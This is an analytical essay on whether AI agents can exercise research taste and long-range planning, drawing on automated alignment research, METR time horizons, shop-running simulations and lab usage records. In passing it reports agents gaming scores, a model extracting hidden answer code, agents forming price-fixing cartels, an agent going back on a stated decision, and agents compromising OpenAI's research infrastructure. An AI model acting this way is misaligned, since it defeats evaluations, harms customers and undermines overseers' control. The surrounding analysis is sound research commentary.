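The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60 per cent of answers right, and the strong student would get 80 per cent right if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the student to 70 per cent recovers half the gap. Two researchers recovered 23 per cent of the gap, which would bring the student in this example to 64.6 per cent. The agents recovered 97 per cent, which would bring it to 79.4 per cent.

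In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed the experiments. People chose the problem, the models and the data, wrote the scoring, and gave each agent a different starting direction. The comparison with human researchers also gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, while the agents ran for 800 hours in total and could invent their own methods. The paper acknowledges that Anthropic deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, because it had one objective measure of success.

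The agents' methods didn't always work elsewhere. The best one recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics and 47 per cent on computer code. When the researchers adapted one of the top methods to Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Some agents also found ways to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and had the strong model give that answer and ignore its teacher. People caught and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues conclude that the difficult part of such research is shifting from having ideas to designing measures that agents can't exploit.

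Even so, several directions succeeded that the researchers had expected to fail. These successes are as much evidence against the researchers' taste as evidence for the agents'.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with 28 human researchers at correcting bad behaviour in language models. The study covered ten kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving or flattering users. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train the behaviour out of a small model, and each attempt took about half an hour of training. The human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, each had up to eight hours to write down a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, and the study's team carried them out.

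The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. A method had to improve all of a problem's three to five benchmarks to score above zero.

But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts per problem. Taking the best of 150 scores also overstates the agents' performance, because the top score is partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 2 points, the top one would appear about 5 points better than it was. Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They read it as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents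 search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

Their other experiment is more directly relevant to whether people should choose the direction. They compared 30 new runs, each started from one of the researchers' ideas, with 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't improve the results. In the weak-supervision study, by contrast, starting directions from people had helped a great deal. Agents without these directions quickly settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers.

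The two findings are compatible. The directions that helped were deliberately vague, such as a suggestion to try reweighting the training data, and they helped mainly by stopping nine agents from all trying the same thing. Someone with no special insight into the problem might have done this equally well by assigning topics from a textbook. The directions that didn't help were specific proposals from experienced people, where research taste should have made a difference. However, all the runs had access to the same survey of published research, so the agents that chose their own directions were also building on human ideas.

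### Agents with a question but no score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran an experiment without a score. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave an agent the central question of each, without the paper's methods or findings. The agent, which again ran on Claude Opus 4.8, was asked to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would. They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

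The agents did all the engineering without help, and their early proposals closely resembled the directions the human authors had taken. They went wrong afterwards, when they tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated artificially, found no effect, and presented these weak negative results as discoveries. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course again, and finished with more than half the credit unspent.

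As instructed, the agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their existing findings.

Hypothesis generation was therefore not the main weakness. The agents lacked the research taste needed once there are results, such as knowing how much evidence would answer the question and whether a failure means the idea is wrong or only the test was poor. A supervisor might have corrected this in a few minutes by telling the agents to find real data and start again.

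Two cases can't show how common such failures are. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the faults, such as exceeding the page limit and misjudging how much time was left, look more like ordinary defects that developers could fix than a lack of taste. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

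Claude Opus 4.8 thus beat researchers' untested ideas when it received a score after each attempt, but fell well short of researchers when it had to judge its own progress. The problems also differed, so the missing score may not explain the whole contrast. A missing score would fit the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw, though, because an agent with a score doesn't need to judge whether its evidence is good enough.

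### Choosing the next step

For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic tried to measure this kind of judgment by reviewing sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a direction that led nowhere useful before the session got back on track. Anthropic then showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher's step or the proposed one was better. The best model available in November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and the best one in April 2026 won 64 per cent.

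Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had chosen badly, so the figures don't show that the model chooses better than the researchers do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

Nobody knows how a researcher's normal day divides between detours, where the researcher goes wrong, and strong moves. If every moment were one or the other, and the newer model won 64 per cent of comparisons at detours and 20 per cent at strong moves, detours would have to make up about 68 per cent of moments for the model to win half of the comparisons overall.

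Anthropic uses the detours to compare models, and the selection matters less for that because every model faced the same moments. With 129 comparisons, the 64 per cent result has a margin of error of about eight points, so the rise from 51 per cent is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The judge was given the disappointing outcome of the researcher's choice, but it had no outcome for the model's suggestion because nobody had carried it out. Untried proposals also did well with readers in Si and colleagues' study, but they did less well once someone carried them out. Another problem is that the judge was a Claude model assessing other Claude models, and it may favour suggestions like its own. The 20 per cent result on the strong moves shows that it didn't automatically favour Claude's answer, but in those cases it had been told that the human choice had worked. A more reliable test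 would return to some of the detours, follow the model's suggestion and record the results.

### Whether research taste is one more skill to learn

Anthropic says that people still have better research taste than AI and describes two possible futures. In one, AI systems learn taste, just as they learned to explain why a joke is funny after failing at it for a while. In the other, models never acquire good taste, and people spend their time setting directions for a growing amount of machine work. The company finds it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could produce good taste.

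A more sceptical reading is that the experiments hardly measure taste, because a person had already picked the problem in each one. People asked about leukaemia, wrote the formula for the performance gap, chose the benchmarks for deception and noticed that a training run kept crashing. The agents then searched for solutions, and doing that well is little evidence that they can find a problem worth working on.

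The sceptical reading is right about choosing problems, but not about all the decisions made while working on one. Most definitions of taste, including Anthropic's, also cover these decisions, such as which result to trust or when to abandon an approach. Models seem to be getting better at them, and human experts are worse at them than researchers might like to think. Experts preferred proposals that later lost their lead, expected some directions to fail that then succeeded, and often wrote methods that scored nothing. The two rejected papers show that agents in mid-2026 were still bad at such decisions when they had no score to guide them, but not that this weakness will last.

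Agents may also not need taste in some fields. Anthropic suggests that the volume of trials could make up for a lack of it, since an agent that can easily try everything doesn't need to know in advance what will work. That depends on how long a trial takes. Running 150 half-hour trials one after another takes just over three days. If a water utility needed three months to test each explanation for its burst pipes, 150 tests would take more than 37 years, so it would still need someone or something to pick the right few.

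Choosing a research problem takes both a forecast and a value judgment. The forecast is about whether the problem can be solved and what a solution would lead to. Agents could get better at this, as they have at other forecasts, although the feedback is slow. The value judgment is about priorities, such as whether to work on blindness or leukaemia first, and a better forecast of the chances of success doesn't settle that.

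A common objection to forecasts of automated research is that choosing the problem matters most. Anthropic replies that paradigm-changing ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This may be less true of fields with no obvious quantity to scale up than it is of AI. The company also reports that its employees now have far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue. Choosing among them has therefore become a larger part of the work there, whether people or AI systems end up doing it.

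There is little data for training agents in research taste. Published papers report the final idea and leave out most of the failures and changes of mind. Li and Chen propose recording each step of a project as it happens, along with the evidence and reasoning behind it, and training agents to predict the next step instead of a finished idea. They compared 35 existing research agents and found that none keeps such a record. Their own collection contains only eight projects, and they haven't yet trained a model on it. People also can't reliably report their own reasoning, so some of the recorded reasons would be wrong. But a laboratory whose researchers work through an agent all day already has much of the data, because the sessions show what people tried next and how it turned out. If the laboratory trained an agent on them, its researchers would be like the experts in Catalini and colleagues'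 model, whose corrections train their replacements.

Anthropic suggests that if agents found much better ways for a weak supervisor to train a strong model, developers could use those methods to teach agents tasks that are hard to score, such as deciding the scope of a research project.

To test problem choice directly, agents and researchers could each pick their own problems, other people could work on both sets, and reviewers could compare the results without knowing who picked each problem. This would apply Si and colleagues' design one step earlier. It would cost more and take longer, and the reviewers would still have to decide which results were worth having.

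## Tests of planning over long periods

Researchers have many tests of how well agents finish long tasks but few of how well they choose a course of action over years. For example, a water utility might give an agent a week's work rewriting its billing software. The task is long, but someone has already chosen it, and the agent can run tests to check whether the new program works. The utility does long-range planning when it decides whether to spend the money on software or pipes, and whether to change course in year three.

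### How METR measures long tasks

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses to track progress. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. Every doubling of task length counts equally, so a curve that gives 80 per cent for one-hour tasks and 20 per cent for sixteen-hour tasks crosses 50 per cent at four hours, two doublings from each.

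A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the odds on a single task can be very different. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

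In May 2026 METR estimated the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. It gave only a lower bound because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then. A month later, METR's (2026) estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

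METR published an update in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, agents would reach tasks of a working year, about 2,000 hours, in another 20 months. But each doubling may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

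Even a horizon of a working year would be weak evidence of strategic ability. The tasks come with a fixed goal and a success criterion that a computer can check, so the agent never has to decide what is worth doing. The measure also counts hours of work and leaves out how long the consequences take to arrive. If the utility's planner needs two weeks to write a ten-year replacement plan, the plan counts as only an 80-hour task.

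METR's update included some tasks that call for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results as evidence about how far AI could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer to research taste than to planning over years, but they show that progress on checkable work carries over unevenly to tasks that call for judgment.

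### Horizons on everyday work

Agents do worse on real company work. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that its agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23 and 13 per cent. The success rate also depends on the kind of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

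Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that extrapolate METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by the time its contractors take. They start with little context, and someone who already knows a project might be up to ten times faster. After a tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates would still be three to four times as long as Naam's. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

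Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's general index of AI capability, met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. Someone had chosen the tasks in advance, so the models fell short even without having to set strategy.

### Agents in charge of a shop

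Running a business comes closer to long-range planning, because early decisions affect what is possible later. Andon Labs, a company that tests autonomous agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench to test this. In the second version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It negotiates with honest and dishonest suppliers, sets prices, pays daily fees, and deals with late deliveries and demands for refunds. The score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

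In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of $500 into an average of about $8,000. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 in the year. The model made about an eighth of that. But the $63,000 is calculated rather than based on human players' results, and a real shopkeeper might also fall well short of it.

Later models have not improved steadily. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* ranks Claude Opus 4.7 first. According to Distill Intelligence, a site that collects news about AI companies, the newer Claude Fable 5 underperformed and formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs. A cartel can raise the final balance, so in one sense these agents pursued the goal that people had set. But the score doesn't account for whether an agent broke the law, or for the future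 business it would lose by cheating customers, which the owner of a real shop would have to consider.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. The shop lost money. The agent passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave Anthropic's employees a discount although they were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed out the problem with the discounts, the agent announced that it would end them, but it resumed them within days.

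The shop mostly stopped losing money in a second phase, which used newer Claude models. Anthropic also gave the agent better records of its costs and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting to customers. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped less. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. People diagnosed the business's problems and chose the remedies, so the improvement partly reflects their planning.

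By August 2025, agents were running seven real vending machines, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). They made all the business decisions, including what to stock and which suppliers to use, and could pay Andon Labs to help with orders and restocking. People had still decided to set up vending machines, where to put them, and which model would run them. The choice of model mattered at a café in Stockholm, where ZenML reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 before a GPT model replaced it. ZenML lists poor long-term planning and susceptibility to manipulation among the problems in such deployments.

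It is sometimes hard to tell whether an agent's loss was strategic or a mistake. Distill Intelligence mentions that Mona, an Andon Labs agent managing a physical business, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales but lost money on one event for "strategic exposure". A human manager might do the same to attract future customers. Judging the decision requires knowing whether customers came back, which the event's accounts don't record.

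Researchers can repeat a simulated year many times, which they can't do with a real business, but models sometimes detect that they are in a simulation. To get some of the benefits of both, Andon Labs makes what it calls digital clones, which copy the state of a real business into a simulation and continue from there. IntuitionLabs describes Andon Labs' aim as preparing for organisations that agents run with no human in the loop. So far, Andon Labs' tests cover months of shopkeeping, in which the agents are given the business and its purpose.

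### Business plans and business advice

In other experiments, AI devises the strategy itself. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, used material from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition and found that language models could write business plans about as well as entrepreneurs and judge them about as well as investors. The models are now old, but a more lasting weakness is that the standard of comparison was investors' opinions of plans that nobody had yet carried out. In Si and colleagues' study, experts' opinions of research proposals were a poor guide to results, and business plans may be no easier to judge.

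For five months, Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, while the others received a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to business results. Results improved by about 15 per cent for owners whose businesses had been doing well and fell by about 8 per cent for those whose businesses had been doing badly. The adviser couldn't carry out its own plans, so these results reflect what owners did with its suggestions. This is also an early result for GPT-4, and five months is long enough to measure the effect of a price change but too short for most investments.

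In *Generative AI and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had language models compare business models in two sets of 60. Single verdicts were often inconsistent and biased, but combining many of them produced rankings similar to those of human experts. An agent could collect a hundred verdicts at little cost, while a board can't do the same with investors. However, this study, too, used expert opinion as its standard.

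In *Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models and people to rank 30 live technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much they would raise. The projects had launched after the models' training ended, so the models couldn't have seen the outcomes in training. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual results, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. The human evaluators scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Combining people with the model didn't improve on the model alone.

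With only 30 projects, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.87, and one of 0.45 with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.7. The experiment still counts against the idea that experienced people have an intuition about ventures that a machine lacks. However, the models were predicting what backers would pay within weeks, and the founders had already thought of the ventures and decided to launch them.

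### Forecasts as an ingredient of plans

Forecasting tournaments test that kind of prediction on a much larger scale. They usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent for something that happens scores 0.04, while always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

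The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares language models with the public and with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). At the time, the institute extrapolated that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a system by the British start-up Mantic finished eighth in a field of mostly human forecasters. The gap was already narrowing when these results came out, and several generations of models have followed since.

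A utility with better forecasts would make better plans, but its board would still have to decide whether to build a reservoir or accept rationing if a drought was forecast. Planning also requires forecasts of what would happen under each option, which most tournaments don't score. For example, the board needs to know how many outages there would be if it replaced Harbour's pipes first, and how many if it started with Hillside's. It can only do one of these, so one of the two forecasts can never be tested.

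### How long it takes to tell good planners from bad

Suppose half of one planner's plans succeed and 60 per cent of another's do. To detect the difference reliably, a researcher needs a large number of plans from each. The usual formula for the number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, n is 7.84 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385 plans in each group. The test would need only 36 plans in each group to distinguish 50 per cent from 80, but more than 1,500 to distinguish 50 from 55. If the plans run for five years, the last ones can't be scored until five years after they start.

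The formula assumes that one plan's success is independent of another's. A recession could ruin hundreds of plans at once, in which case 385 plans would be far too few. But a researcher who measures how many hours of outage each plan prevents, rather than only whether it succeeded, might need fewer.

For training agents, the long wait for results is a bigger problem than the small number of plans. Agents can work in parallel, so a developer with enough customers could have 400 plans under way next month. But reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by repeating what scored well, has made most progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can score an attempt immediately. Newsroom America reports that it is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A five-year plan written in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, came due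 only in November 2026, after developers had replaced the models of 2021 many times over. The agent also couldn't learn from a single verdict after five years which of its hundreds of decisions had been wrong.

Developers can use quicker signals, but each can mislead. If the utility judges its agent by bursts in the first year, the agent will learn to patch the pipes that are about to fail and neglect those that will fail in year eight. Developers could also give an agent the records available in 2016, ask for a ten-year plan and compare it with what happened. But a model trained on later documents may have already learned about the 2022 drought, and the records cover only the results of the plan the utility chose. Testing in a simulator rewards plans that work in the simulator, which may not work on the real pipes.

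The same arithmetic applies to people. A planner who completes one five-year plan at a time will finish eight in a forty-year career. If one planner succeeds 60 per cent of the time and a colleague 50 per cent, the better planner will retire with the better record only 56 per cent of the time. They will tie 18 per cent of the time, and the worse planner will look better the remaining 25 per cent or so. Experienced planners may have learned a lot from smaller decisions with quicker results, but few could prove from their record that they are good at the large ones.

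Boards that keep a human planner and vendors that sell agents therefore both have little evidence about which chooses better. Catalini and colleagues observe that businesses first adopted AI widely where people could check the output in seconds, as with chat, images and short pieces of code. Long-range plans are among the slowest outputs to check.

### Acting on a theory that the data don't support

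Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that people have an advantage that better prediction can't remove. A language model learns from what people have written, so it tends to reproduce whatever most of the evidence supports. They imagine a model trained in 1633 on all the scientific texts of the time. Its answers would follow the majority view that Galileo was wrong to claim that the Earth moves round the Sun.

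People can instead believe something that the data don't yet support and work out what would have to be true for it to succeed. Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. Around 1900, people had good reasons to doubt that a heavy machine could fly, including failed attempts and the opinions of prominent scientists. The Wright brothers had a causal theory. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and looked for a solution to each. They used the theory to choose experiments, which produced new data. On this view, an entrepreneur profits from a belief that others reject, because an opportunity that the existing data clearly supported would already have attracted competitors.

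Catalini and colleagues think this advantage will disappear. They expect agents to work out what to do by simulating the consequences, and argue that agents will no longer depend on a fixed record of the past because they will also retrieve new information as it appears, learn continually and run experiments. They suggest that much of human intuition may be the processing of data that nobody has yet learned to compress.

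The flight example supports Felin and Holweg less than it first seems. It shows that a model restricted to old text would miss the discovery, but the Wrights also built gliders and a wind tunnel, and they corrected errors in the published figures for lift. An agent with a wind tunnel might have done the same. The example was also chosen from among the successes. Other inventors whose theories contradicted the evidence crashed, and an investor in 1900 had to tell the two groups apart beforehand. To show that people are good at predicting which inventors will succeed, Felin and Holweg would need to count the failures too.

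*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) pooled four randomised trials of ordinary founders, covering 759 firms. Founders who were taught to state a theory of their business and test it were more likely to abandon their ideas. The training seems to have made them more willing to doubt a theory, which is useful but different from persisting with an idea despite contrary data.

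Current agents show some of the weakness that Felin and Holweg describe. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment gave up their most ambitious aims after tests went poorly, whereas a researcher with a good theory might have blamed the tests. Akinrele and colleagues cite Belief-R, a benchmark on which many models struggled to revise a conclusion when given new information. Models that revised more readily also tended to change conclusions they should have kept. A long-range planner needs to revise the right conclusions and keep the rest. These results come from particular models, though, and neither implies a permanent limit.

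Results from three AI systems support Catalini and colleagues. AlphaZero found strong chess strategies without studying any human games, and Robin and Co-Scientist proposed treatments that worked in laboratory tests. But AlphaZero had the exact rules of chess, so its simulated games were as good as real ones. Robin and Co-Scientist had people to run the experiments, and results came back quickly enough to use. None of the three systems had to commit money for years to a theory that most specialists rejected.

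An agent can use the laws of physics to simulate water flowing through a pipe, even in networks nobody has built. It could test a theory about pressure surges this way and then confirm it at one pumping station within a season. No comparable laws describe how Hillside's residents would react to ten years of higher bills, so the agent would have to learn that part of its simulator from past behaviour. Felin and Holweg's objection then applies to the simulator, which would predict that residents will do what they have done before. The agent could correct the simulator by trying the higher bills, but it would have to wait as long as anyone else for the results.

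## Records of who decides when people work with agents

In ordinary work, people choose how much to hand over to an agent, and the companies that sell agents have records of these choices. The records are the most direct evidence of who makes which decisions now. They can't show who should make those decisions, or who could, because a person may make a decision that the agent would have made just as well.

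### Decisions in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest published study of this kind, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect privacy, no researcher read the sessions. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). In the average session, the user made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

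Suppose an engineer at the water utility asks Claude Code for a program that flags pipes likely to burst. She makes seven planning decisions, such as covering only Harbour and using ten years of records. Claude makes three, including one to count only bursts that led to a repair. The measure gives each decision the same weight, so her share of the planning is 70 per cent, which matches the average. Yet Claude's definition of a burst may change the list of pipes more than all seven of her decisions.

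"Planning" in the study also covers both deciding what counts as done, which is part of goal setting, and choosing an approach, which is planning on a small scale. Claude's 30 per cent could be almost entirely choices of approach, or it could include a good number of decisions about goals. Very little of it can be long-range planning, since a typical session has about four exchanges between the user and Claude.

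The design of the tool also affects the result. Claude Code waits for a prompt, so the user makes at least the first decision in every session. If the same model started work automatically whenever an error appeared in a log, people's share of the planning would fall without any change in the model's ability.

Claude did less work between prompts when users made more of the decisions. It took an average of about ten actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command. It took about eight when the user made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions. In about 2 per cent of sessions, Claude averaged more than 100 actions per prompt.

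The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which a program starts the agent or a person sends one instruction with no further conversation. Anthropic says that this is a substantial share of activity. People also have the fewest chances to make decisions during this kind of use. If the utility runs an agent on its sensor data every night, an engineer makes some choices once, when she writes the script, and the agent makes any others that come up during each run. The 70 per cent figure therefore describes only work in which someone was present to make decisions.

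### What expertise adds

The same model rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating depends on knowledge of the task, not on job title. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce, and notices when it mishandles a month-end case.

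A session counted as a "verified success" if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's own confirmation. Anthropic compared sessions that involved the same kind of work, subject, estimated value, month and broad type of occupation:

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
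| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain from knowing the problem well comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge is nearly as useful as mastery. Knowing how to program matters less, since people in software occupations reached verified success in about 30 per cent of their sessions, compared with about 26 per cent for everyone else.

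These results resemble what the Toronto economists would predict, with the agent replacing skill in execution while the user's understanding still matters. But they don't show that the agent has made understanding more valuable, because experts would have done better than novices before Claude Code existed, and the study has no comparison group working without it. A change over time would be better evidence. Anthropic suggests that if the advantage of expertise starts to shrink, models are probably beginning to supply the judgment that users now bring. The seven months of data include a trend for occupations. In sessions that produced code, software workers stayed about five percentage points ahead of everyone else, although both groups improved.

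The model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, which weakens the expertise result. A competent user who runs into a badly documented program may ask confused questions, need correcting and then fail, and the model could rate her a novice because the session went badly. Experts may also ask for tests more often, which leaves more evidence of success in the transcript. Managers had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, but Anthropic notes that they may be more likely to say when they have got what they asked for. Nobody checked whether people used the resulting programs afterwards.

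Experts also delegated more, even though they were best able to direct every detail. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions, and an expert's led to twelve. Much of that difference comes from the kind of work experts do and the models they use. With those and other factors held constant, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9 per cent more actions. That compounds to about 41 per cent from bottom to top, compared with 140 per cent in the raw figures.

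### Agents in OpenAI's research

According to records OpenAI has published on its own researchers, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher from the company's November update, up from 0.5 earlier. The ratio measures how long agents run, not how much they contribute, because eight hours spent watching a training run count the same as eight hours spent writing code.

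High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens (the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) that the agents produced. That share can't establish whether people or agents did the planning. Suppose an agent makes all ten planning decisions in a project, writes 200 tokens for each, and then writes 198,000 tokens of code. Planning accounts for 1 per cent of its output. If people had made all ten decisions in a meeting, the share would be zero, only one percentage point lower.

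Planning done as part of other work, such as choosing which cause of a crash to test first, would probably count as technical help. A category with a small share can also still be growing, since OpenAI reports that agents' output rose in every category between January and August.

Interventions are better evidence because they show what people do while the work is under way. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. That might mean telling the agent it is testing the wrong hypothesis or giving it a missing password, and only the first involves research taste. Some of the tasks might also have succeeded without help. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are probably more common in open-ended research, where people's judgment may matter most.

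The November update added researchers' accounts of where ideas came from. According to the iXBT article, they said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Researchers in safety and in post-training, the stage that refines a model's behaviour, credited people with all the main ideas. Those in pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, said they had developed some solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Staff thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions, though one pre-training researcher was not at all sure this would last.

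These accounts describe where ideas came from more directly than token counts do, but they depend on memory. An idea that takes shape over fifty exchanges with an agent has no obvious author, and the person who has to explain it at a meeting may remember it as her own. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* supports the researchers on one point, listing research judgment and the planning of experiments among the agents' weaknesses. It also reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

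Agents may influence decisions that are recorded as made by people. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with their experiments. A researcher who would once have asked a colleague why her experiment failed can now ask an agent. If the agent's explanation determines what she tries next, she still makes the decision, but the agent has some of the real authority over it.

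The clearest human decisions in OpenAI's account are about permission. On July 20, after discovering that agents had already compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training and restored it with more restrictions. On August 7 it restricted work on Astra because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the week that followed, the computing power allocated to training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent, but a rise in the allocation to other models offset about 85 per cent of that fall. The August decision therefore took effect within days but hardly changed the total amount of this kind of work.

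### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as one of three kinds of measurement that would let outsiders follow AI development. The other two measure how well people oversee agents and how companies divide their computing power.

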